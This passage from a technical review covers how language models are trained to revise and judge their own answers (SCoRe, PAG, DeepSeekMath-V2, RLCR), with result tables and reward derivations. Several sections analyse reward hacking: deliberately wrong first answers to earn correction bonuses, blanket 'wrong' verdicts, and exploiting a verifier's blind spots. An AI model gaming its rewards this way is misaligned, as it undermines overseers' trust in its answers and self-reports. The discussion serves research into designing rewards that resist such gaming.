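| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

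After Pair-SFT, revision raised the model's accuracy by 1.8 points instead of lowering it by 11.2. Of that 13-point improvement, 12.2 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 0.8 from correcting more wrong answers. When the training data also included examples in which both the first and the revised answer were right, the Pair-SFT model corrected no wrong answers and changed no right answers to wrong ones.

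Kumar and colleagues found two causes. One is that the recorded mistakes differ from the mistakes the model makes after training. As training went on, the Pair-SFT model corrected more of the errors in the original model's first answers, even on new problems, but fewer of the errors in its own. Results were similar in a programming test. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%, but reviewing its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

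The other cause is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to repeat its first answer. The fine-tuned models often returned their first answer with few or no edits. Training on fresh examples from the current model would remove the mismatch between recorded and actual mistakes, but Kumar and colleagues argue that it would not prevent the collapse.

Training on examples of correction also failed to teach models to correct themselves within longer reasoning. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) collected two successful solutions by Qwen3-8B to each of about 6,000 problems, one in which the model replaced a wrong answer and one in which it only confirmed right answers. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on different mixtures of these solutions. Llama followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0% of the time when none of its training examples contained corrections,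 and 5.3% when all of them did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%.

### Why rewarding the second answer is not enough

In reinforcement learning, the model practises correcting its own current mistakes, so the mistakes it trains on match the ones it makes. Kumar and colleagues first tried plain reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for a correct second answer. The first and second answers both became more accurate, since the same model writes both, but the difference in accuracy between them did not grow. The model soon kept its first answer in most of its reviews.

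A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether a model corrects a wrong first answer or repeats a right one. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 training questions right at first and then corrects 20 of its wrong answers, while a second model gets 80 right at first and repeats every answer. Both receive a total reward of 80, though only the first has learned to revise.

Repeating the first answer is probably also easier to learn. Reviewing its answers lowered the untrained model's score by 11.2 points, which it could regain at once by copying its first answer. After that, it could keep raising its reward by writing better first answers.

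### The two stages of SCoRe

Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) to make copying less attractive. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 if the first and second answers are right, and 0 otherwise. Stage I rewards only the second answer and holds the first close to what the original model would write:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r_2] \;-\; \beta_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid q)\big)$$

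For mathematics, $\beta_2$ was 0.1, ten times the weight of the ordinary KL penalty that applies to both answers throughout training. If first attempts stay at about 52.6% correct, a model that copies them will also get about 52.6% of its second answers right, so it has to make corrections to do better. During this stage, the model continued to change its answers on the second attempt much more often than under plain two-turn training.

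Stage II starts from the resulting model, removes the strict penalty on the first answer and rewards both answers. The second answer also earns a *progress bonus* of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, which is positive for a repair and negative for a spoiled answer:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)\,\big] \;-\; \beta_1 \cdot (\text{KL penalty on both answers})$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the four outcomes earn the following rewards:

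| Outcome | First answer | Second answer, with bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0→1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1→0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $\alpha$ is above 1, a wrong answer that the model later fixes earns a larger total reward ($1+\alpha$) than two right answers (2). Kumar and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$, so the totals were 11 and 2. A model that learned from these totals could get more reward by answering wrongly on purpose and then correcting itself, a form of reward hacking.

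SCoRe avoids this by giving each answer credit only for its own reward. According to the paper's appendix, the first answer's tokens receive only $r_1$, and the bonus applies only to the second answer's tokens. A wrong first answer therefore earns no reward, even if the model then corrects it. The KL penalty also discourages large changes to the first answer, but its weight in Stage II is only 0.01, so it's a much weaker restraint.

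A developer who overlooks this detail could create the bad incentive. Suppose GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, based on the totals in the table. If a group contains one trajectory of each kind, the advantages are +0.63 for 1→1, +1.26 for 0→1, −1.26 for 1→0 and −0.63 for 0→0. The average advantage is then −0.32 for right first answers and +0.32 for wrong ones, so training would make right first answers less common.

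Separate credit also changes what the bonus does. The bonus now makes the second answer count $1+\alpha$ times as much, compared with the first answer's reward and the KL penalty, but it doesn't make repairing a wrong answer more valuable than keeping a right one. After a right first answer, keeping it earns 1 and spoiling it earns −2. After a wrong first answer, repairing it earns 3 and failing to repair it earns 0. The difference is 3 in both cases, and would be 1 without the bonus.

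Kumar and colleagues also tried passing 80% of the second answer's reward back to the first, with $\alpha = 1$, but the model still collapsed into repeating its first answer. In that set-up, a right first answer that the model keeps receives 1.8, and a wrong one that it fixes receives 1.6, so answering wrongly on purpose would not have increased the reward. With $\alpha = 10$, the right first answer would still receive 1.8, but the wrong one would receive 8.8.

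### Results and ablations

| Model and test | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash with SCoRe, MATH | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro untrained, HumanEval | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro with SCoRe, HumanEval | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

The model shows little sign of making deliberate mistakes on its first attempts. First-attempt accuracy on MATH rose by 7.4 points, and on HumanEval the model solved two fewer of the 164 problems.

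When reviewing its answers to the 500 MATH test problems, the model trained with SCoRe corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right ones to wrong. By McNemar's test, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in 10,000. The paper reports a 15.6-point improvement on MATH, which is the difference between this 4.4-point gain and the untrained model's 11.2-point loss. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 come from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. For the programming model, tested on HumanEval, correcting more wrong answers accounts for 7.3 of the 9.2 points of improvement.

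To find out which parts of the method mattered, Kumar and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time and tested on MATH:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
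| No first answers from the current model | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 |

When the model was trained only on single answers, review lowered its accuracy instead of raising it. Among the versions that kept two-turn training, the gain from review shrank most, almost to zero, when the first answers did not come from the current model. The evidence that the bonus helps is weaker, because removing it lowered second-attempt accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500, which could easily arise by chance between two training runs.

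Later work supports training in stages, though the stages vary. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains a model to reason well step by step and then to correct itself. Training both abilities together instead lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.8 points. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code for charts, begins by generating several revisions of the same first output and training only on the revisions.

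Small models may need help before Stage I can work. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that this stage can itself collapse when the model can hardly correct anything at first. Stage I no longer collapsed after the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on its own first programs followed by second programs from Gemini. Imitation may therefore be useful preparation even if it can't teach revision by itself. Kumar and colleagues did get SCoRe to work on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, but the improvement was mostly in its first answers. Their accuracy on MATH rose from 16.8% to 23.0%, and reviewing them added one point.

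### Revising answers or sampling more of them

A model trained to revise its answers still has to outperform majority voting over the same number of answers. Kumar and colleagues had their SCoRe model generate 32 answers per MATH problem. Majority voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When the model wrote 16 independent answers and revised each once, accuracy rose by 10.5 points.

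This comparison counts only the number of answers, so it ignores the extra text the model must process when it revises. It also uses the same model for revision and voting. A model trained only on single answers gave better first answers than the SCoRe model (61.8% against 60.0%), so a vote among its answers would be a stronger baseline. Over ten attempts, the SCoRe model's accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off.

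### Training with several attempts

The Gemini models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, but researchers still use SCoRe. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reimplemented it as a baseline for a newer method and kept the original $\alpha$ of 10. Other researchers have changed the task so that the model no longer gains by copying.

In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) told the model when its answer was wrong. They trained Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B on 8,000 problems and allowed between one and five attempts at each. A correct answer on any attempt earned the full reward, so the model gained nothing by repeating a wrong answer, which made SCoRe's two stages unnecessary.

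On five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy averaged 45.6% with one attempt and 52.5% with two, so the second attempt corrected about 13% of the wrong first answers. For the same model trained on single answers, a second attempt raised accuracy only from 42.3% to 43.2%, correcting under 2% of the wrong first answers. The exchange ended as soon as an answer was right, so neither model could change a right answer to a wrong one, and the experiment doesn't measure intrinsic self-correction.

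Chung and colleagues suggest that this training may also improve first answers. In a separate comparison with a single attempt, their model averaged 45.4% and the ordinary model 43.5%. This advantage is doubtful, because their model scored higher only on two small competition sets, tied on a third benchmark, and scored lower on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

Training over several attempts raises the question of credit again. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, also tell the model whether each attempt succeeded. Rewarding each attempt for its own correctness keeps a later success from reinforcing a wrong first answer, but they show that it gives too much weight to early attempts. If the first attempt succeeds with probability $p_1$, and a second attempt after a failure succeeds with probability $p_2$, the chance of success within two attempts is

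$$P = p_1 + (1-p_1)\,p_2$$

With $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 0.8. Raising $p_1$ to 0.7 increases this chance only to 0.85, because the second attempt would have succeeded in half of those extra cases anyway. Ildiz and colleagues therefore multiply the first attempt's advantage by an estimate of $1-p_2$, the chance that the second attempt fails.

In tests with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MATH and on mazes, this weighting gave the highest success rate within two attempts, mainly because second attempts improved. Rewarding each attempt without the weighting improved first attempts more, so the model needed fewer attempts on average. The proof for the weighted method assumes that a second answer depends on the question and the attempt number but not on the content of the first answer. That assumption excludes the main reason to show a model its earlier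 work, so the experiments support the method better than the proof does.

A second model can also supply the criticism. Yuan and Xie (2025), in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, trained one model to answer and another to criticise. With both models based on Ministral, a majority vote over five successive answers scored 63.2% on MATH 500, against 58.2% for the first answer. The gains were 2.6 points for models based on Llama 3.1 and 1.6 points for those based on Qwen2.5. Some of each gain may come from the voting rather than the revision, since a vote over five answers is being compared with a single answer. A single model they trained to do both jobs struggled on the harder benchmarks.

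The effects of such training also vary by task. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) trains models on their own sequences of attempts. The chance that a right answer followed a wrong one rose from about 29% to 51% for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on science questions, but fell below the untrained model's level for Qwen3-8B on programming problems. Both results come from the training problems, so they don't show how well the ability carries over to new ones.

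### Review inside long reasoning traces

Reinforcement learning has taught many newer models to write long chains of reasoning, called traces, in which they often reach an answer and then keep checking it without being asked. To find out whether this checking changes the answer, Kang and colleagues examined 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to mark every place where a trace stated a possible final answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct.

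In over 90% of cases, the next answer confirmed the previous one, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reviews turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Those percentages understate how useful review is, because most reviews follow right answers, which need no correction. Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found a first answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. If the detector always stopped the model just after its first answer, further reasoning would have corrected about a fifth of the wrong first answers, after subtracting any right ones it made wrong. The true figure may be lower, since the detector could have stopped the model before it settled on an answer.

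Reinforcement learning appears to improve a model's first answer far more than its review of that answer. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. In the smaller model, first answers improved by 7.7 points and the contribution of review grew by 0.1 points. In the larger model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern in plain two-turn training, where both attempts improved but the difference between them did not increase.

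Models also check intermediate steps. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, had GPT-5 classify these checks in traces from four models and found that about 85–95% confirmed the earlier step. At those rates, a trace with 20 checks would still contain one to three corrections. The researchers cut token use by up to 20.3% without losing accuracy by skipping checks that resembled earlier unnecessary ones. Checks were more common on easier problems, so models don't seem to check only where errors are likely.

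When a model changes strategy partway through a reasoning trace, it is often less likely to reach the right answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) found such changes in about 6% of more than a million traces. On mathematics problems, a small Qwen2.5 model answered correctly in 14.4% of traces with a change and 32.7% of traces without one. Among traces for the same problem, the difference was still about 8 percentage points. This doesn't prove that changing strategy does harm, since a model may be more likely to change strategy when its first approach is failing.

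*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) examines 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on competition problems. Early, isolated corrections often appeared in successful traces, while repeated corrections late in a trace were more common in wrong ones.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted an error partway through a model's reasoning and let it continue. The model corrected the error in 27% of the continuations without being asked to review its reasoning. Reviews corrected wrong answers far less often in Kang and colleagues' traces. However, every altered trace contained an error to find, and an inserted error may be easier to notice than one the model made itself. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released by 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may make better use of their checks.

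### Improvement without an accurate verdict

A model reviewing its answer often solves the problem again, perhaps more carefully, so its second attempts can score higher even if it has not recognised which first answers were wrong. In one of SCoRe's examples, the task is to find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. The model first multiplied 4, 6 and 8 to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. In its second answer, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, got 24 and correctly gave the final remainder as 3. The second solution doesn't mention the earlier error. Kumar and colleagues noticed that the trained model tended to show more steps in some calculations when it revised them, which would help even if it had not found a mistake.

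Such a model can improve its score while spoiling few right answers. Suppose it always solves 60 of 100 questions and solves each of the other 40 with a probability of 10% on the first attempt and 20% on the second, without looking at its first answer. On average, its score rises from 64 to 68, with 7.2 answers repaired and 3.2 spoiled. On MATH, the SCoRe model gained a similar 4.4 points but spoiled only 1.4% of answers. This lower share suggests that it made some use of its first answer, but it may simply have copied more of that answer's text.

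d'Aliberti and Ribeiro produced a larger gain without asking for any verdict. They had models answer each question again after a fixed cue to reconsider, whether the first answer was right or wrong. On MATH-500, the small Qwen2.5 model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Out of 320,000 pairs of answers, the second pass repaired 50,574 and spoiled 23,500. On crossword clues, repairs and losses nearly cancelled out, at 5,380 and 5,004. The model may have judged some of its answers correctly along the way, but the gain alone doesn't show that it did.

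An accurate verdict doesn't guarantee a better second answer either. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), researchers used a classifier on a model's activations to flag probable errors, then asked the model to revise those answers. Accuracy fell by 3 points. When they used the answer key to select only wrong answers for revision, accuracy rose by just 1 point. According to *AhaPro* (2026), a model that notices a conflict in its reasoning can still fail to find a better answer, or find one and not adopt it.

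Two comparisons would help show whether a trained reviser judges its first answer when revising it. A tester could ask for a second solution with the same instructions but hide the first answer. If accuracy stays the same, seeing the first answer did not improve it. The tester could also show the model a right first answer to a question in one conversation and a wrong one in another, then count how often it replaces each. A model that replaces both equally often is solving the problem again without telling right answers from wrong ones.

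## Rewarding correct verdicts during training

A developer can train a model to judge its own answers by asking it for an explicit verdict on each one and rewarding it when the verdict matches an answer key or another source of labels. A model trained to revise its answers, by contrast, may just solve each problem again without judging its first attempt.

### A verdict between two answers

*PAG*, short for "Policy as Generative Verifier", trains one model both to answer mathematics problems and to judge its answers:

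1. The model writes an answer.
2. A fixed prompt tells it to check the solution step by step, explain any mistake, and end with "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong".
3. If the verdict is "correct", the exchange ends. If it is "wrong", the model writes a second answer.

An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key, and a verdict earns 1 if it correctly judges its answer. As in SCoRe, the second answer also earns a bonus for improving on the first, here with $\alpha = 1$. Each reward applies only to the turn that earned it.

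The model revises only answers that it has judged incorrect. When the researchers made it revise every answer, it soon began to repeat its first answers, the same behaviour collapse that Kumar and colleagues had seen. Selective revision prevented this without SCoRe's separate first stage.

### Why verdicts need their own reward

When the researchers counted later rewards towards earlier turns, the model learned to call every answer incorrect. Its recall on incorrect answers rose to 100%, and its recall on correct answers fell to zero.

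A small example shows why. Suppose that a second answer is right 95% of the time if the first was right, and 20% of the time if the first was wrong. Leaving out the bonus, a verdict earns the following on average:

| Verdict | Credit | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | Own reward only | 1 | 0 |
| "Wrong" | Own reward only | 0 | 1 |
| "Correct" | Own and later rewards | 1 | 0 |
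| "Wrong" | Own and later rewards | 0.95 | 1.2 |

With separate rewards, the verdict "wrong" earns more reward on average than "right" only if the answer is more likely to be wrong than right. When later rewards count too, rejecting a correct answer lowers the total reward by 0.05, because the model can recover the missing reward by giving the right answer again, while accepting a wrong answer lowers it by 1.2. "Wrong" is then the better verdict unless the answer has more than a 96% chance of being right.

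Other ways of assigning rewards failed too. When only the last output in the exchange earned a reward, the model learned to call every answer correct and never revised. When the first answer earned no reward, training also failed, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking, in which the model writes arbitrary first answers because these are easy to recognise as wrong. This result is less clear, since they also report that recall on wrong answers fell to zero, which doesn't fit a model that calls nearly everything wrong.

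### Large gains in verdicts, small gains from revision

The researchers tested verdicts on each model's own answers to the 500 problems in MATH500:

| Model | Correct verdicts | Recall on right answers | Recall on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 30.3% | 52.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with SCoRe | 8.2% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with PAG | 81.7% | 91.2% | 65.8% |
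| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 47.5% | 57.8% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with SCoRe | 62.5% | 74.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with PAG | 90.7% | 94.2% | 76.4% |

The low scores probably include many verdicts that the scoring script could not read. The small SCoRe model probably often failed to end with either of the two required sentences, and the script counted this as an error whether the answer was right or wrong. If all of its verdicts were readable, reversing them would make 91.8% correct, better than any model in the table, which seems unlikely.

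The same problem seems to affect the 7B model before training. It judged 57.8% of right answers correct and 14.3% of wrong answers incorrect. If it judged right answers incorrect no more often than wrong ones, at least about 28% of its verdicts on right answers were unreadable. The rise from 47.5% to 90.7% would then partly reflect learning to state a verdict in the required form.

A better comparison is with a judge that always answers "correct". That judge would be right 80.3% of the time, because the trained 7B model solved 80.3% of the problems at the first attempt. The model's own verdicts were right 90.7% of the time, about ten points better. It correctly judged 94.2% of its right answers and 76.4% of its wrong ones, so it can often tell the two apart.

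Across MATH500 and three harder benchmarks, revision raised the trained 7B model's average accuracy from 36.3% to 38.3%. The untrained model scored 32.7% before revision and 32.8% after, so most of the trained model's improvement in final accuracy came from better first answers. SCoRe gained slightly more from revision (34.8% to 37.4%) but started from weaker first answers.

The recall figures suggest that correcting wrong answers is now the main obstacle. Out of 100 MATH500 answers, the trained 7B model flags about 15 wrong ones and 5 right ones. Perfect revision of those answers would raise accuracy from 80.3% to about 95%, but the model's actual revisions raised it only to 82.3%. The model corrected about 13% of the flagged wrong answers if it spoiled none of the flagged right ones, or about 29% if it spoiled half of them.

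Verdicts can also help when models don't repair their answers. The researchers had models write several answers and pick the one with the highest probability of the verdict "correct". This beat majority voting by about 1 point on MATH500 with the 1.5B model and 1.5 points on AIME 2024 with the 7B model.

### Training only to judge

*PAG* also trained the small model on verdicts alone, and its answers improved too. Chen and colleagues studied this effect in February 2026 with three Qwen2.5 models. They trained one copy of each model with GRPO to answer mathematics problems and another only to judge its own answers.

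To train the judge, they had the current model answer each problem eight times and used an answer key to label each answer right or wrong. They discarded unreadable answers and problems that the model never solved, then chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that always giving the same verdict would earn only half the reward. A third version of each model alternated between periods of answering and judging. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks and the average length of an answer.

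| Model | Trained to answer | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2%, 1,604 tokens | 21.7%, 1,227 tokens | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5%, 3,273 tokens | 29.5%, 1,936 tokens | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9%, 4,458 tokens | 38.4%, 1,152 tokens | 40.3% |

On average, the models trained only to judge were about as accurate as those trained to answer, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens. Accuracy differed more on some benchmarks, such as AIME 2025, where the 7B model scored 18.1% after training to answer and 11.7% after training to judge.

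Chen and colleagues think that the judge-trained models notice errors as they reason and so write less unnecessary checking. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partial solutions and asked the models to continue. The judge-trained model recovered much more often than the others. A simpler explanation for the improvement in accuracy is that judging an answer without a key often means working through the problem, so training to judge also gives practice at solving. The difference in length may arise because training to answer makes solutions longer, rather than because training to judge makes them shorter.

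Training to answer also seems to have worked poorly in these experiments, which made it easier for training to judge to match it. Chen and colleagues' answer-trained 7B model scored 70.9% on MATH500. In *PAG*, the same starting model scored 76.0% before any training and 79.5% after training to answer problems from the same collection. Differences in prompts and grading may explain some of this gap. Chen and colleagues' voting experiment measures the benefit of training to judge more directly, because it includes the untrained 1.5B model. The training raised that model's majority-vote accuracy from 52.2% to 55.2% on MATH500 and from 22.4% to 25.8% on OlympiadBench.

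The evidence that training to answer barely improves judging is also mixed. Training curves for the 1.5B model show this for verdicts on its own answers. The comparison across all three sizes uses solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so it measures judging in general and not self-evaluation:

| Model | Correct verdicts before training | Trained to answer | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
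| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

For the 7B model, training to answer helped almost as much as training to judge. The models are all small by current standards and the problems are all mathematical, so it is uncertain whether larger models would show the same pattern.

### Proofs and their criticisms

Proofs can't be graded against an answer key, because two correct proofs may look nothing alike. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, Shao and colleagues therefore graded proofs with a verifier trained on experts' scores of 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) and 1 (complete and rigorous).

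The second model, the meta-verifier, rated the verifier's lists of faults. Training multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating, so a correct score with invented faults earned no reward.

Because their proof-writing model overrated its own proofs, Shao and colleagues had it follow each proof $Y$ with a written assessment $Z$ that lists faults and gives a score. If the output has the right format, the reward is

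$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z, \qquad R_Z = \big(1-|s'-s|\big)\cdot R_{\mathrm{meta}}$$

Here $R_Y = s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself, and $R_{\mathrm{meta}}$ rates the quality of the written assessment. Assuming $R_{\mathrm{meta}}$ is 1 unless stated otherwise, the possible cases include:

| Proof and assessment | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
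| Wrong proof, honestly marked wrong | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.24 |
| Wrong proof, called perfect | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
| Wrong proof, marked wrong for invented faults ($R_{\mathrm{meta}}=0$) | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
| Proof with minor errors, marked 0.5 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.62 |
| Right proof, called wrong | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 | 0.76 |
| Right proof, recognised as right | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 | 1 |

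The model gets some reward for honestly assessing a wrong proof, but it gets more than three times as much for a correct proof, even if it assesses that proof badly. It therefore can't gain by writing bad proofs that are easy to judge. It gets the most reward by finding and fixing faults before it submits the proof.

"Right" here means that the verifier found no fault. If the verifier overlooks a certain kind of error, the model can earn the full reward for making that error and approving it. To keep the verifier ahead of the improving proof writer, Shao and colleagues needed labels for new, harder proofs. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults it reported. A proof received the lowest reported score if enough reports with that score held up, and a 1 if no reported fault held up. This process replaced human labelling in the last two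 rounds of training.

Experts then marked the finished system's proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs. These results are good evidence that the model can judge its own proofs when given a lot of computation. They don't show how much the 0.24 share of the reward contributed. Measuring that would require training another proof writer without it.

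### Later versions of the idea

*FABSVer* (2026) applies a similar reward to problems with a known answer. The model writes its solution and verdict in one output. A right answer earns 1 with a correct verdict and 0.5 with an incorrect one, while a wrong answer earns 0.25 if the verdict marks it as wrong.

These rewards encourage some overclaiming. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, calling it right earns 0.40 on average, while calling it wrong earns 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35. The model therefore earns more by approving any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If correct verdicts earn a separate reward of 1, as in PAG, the threshold is one in two.

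*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses a meta-verifier to train a separate proof verifier. It accepts a proof only if all eight of the verifier's checks approve it, which makes the verifier stricter without further training. If each check independently had a 40% chance of catching the flaw in a flawed proof, eight checks would catch 98% of flawed proofs. But if each check also had a 5% chance of rejecting a sound proof, eight would reject 34% of sound proofs. In practice, checks by one model repeat some of the same mistakes, so both figures would be lower.

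Other systems assign the roles of writer, judge and reviser without training a single model with rewards for all three. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes one such system, Aletheia, which uses Gemini Deep Think in all three roles to work on research-level mathematics.

### Rewards for honest confidence

DeepSeekMath-V2's reward encourages a model to give the most likely score rather than express how sure it is. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of deserving a 1 and a 40% chance of deserving a 0. Claiming 1 earns an average of 0.6 for the accuracy of the score, compared with 0.5 for claiming 0.5 and 0.4 for claiming 0, so the model does best by claiming the proof is perfect.

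Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, designed a reward that does favour honest confidence. Their method, RLCR, has the model give an answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is the usual one for correctness minus the Brier score:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

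$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model earns the most by stating its actual chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, 0.9 earns 0.27, and 1 earns 0.20. The first term, $p^2$, grows with the chance of being right, so the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

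Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, the highest possible reward, while an answer honestly rated 60% likely to be correct would average −0.24. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard measure of probability forecasts, can create the same incentive to answer wrongly. The reward at confidence $q$ is then $1 + \log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so the honest 60% answer averages about −0.07, still less than the 0 earned by a deliberate error.

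The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with several paragraphs, but some or all of the relevant ones were often missing, which made the answers uncertain. They also tested the model on six other datasets.

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration error | Other tasks: AUROC |
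|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness reward, answer's token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

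RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. But much of that improvement requires little self-knowledge. A model that always gave its overall accuracy, 0.621, as its confidence would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.235, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21.

As measured by AUROC, RLCR's stated confidence was moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the probability of the answer's tokens separated them slightly better, and rescaling those probabilities with labelled answers could improve their calibration. RLCR had a clearer advantage on the other tasks.

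In a second experiment, on mathematics, the separate classifier did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR matched the classifier when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. However, this version was less accurate outside mathematics, at 43.8% compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from asking the model to reflect. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. On tasks it wasn't trained on, the RLCR model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

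### Does training add the ability or bring it out?

Many requests have no correct answer, so the reward can't come from an answer key. Zhang and colleagues instead train a model to predict how another model will rate its response. In their method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, the model answers a request and predicts five scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 then gives the actual scores.

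Training alternates between two phases. In the first, reinforcement learning rewards both good responses and accurate predictions:

$$R = 0.7 \times \text{quality} + 0.3 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{mean error}}{9}\right)^2$$

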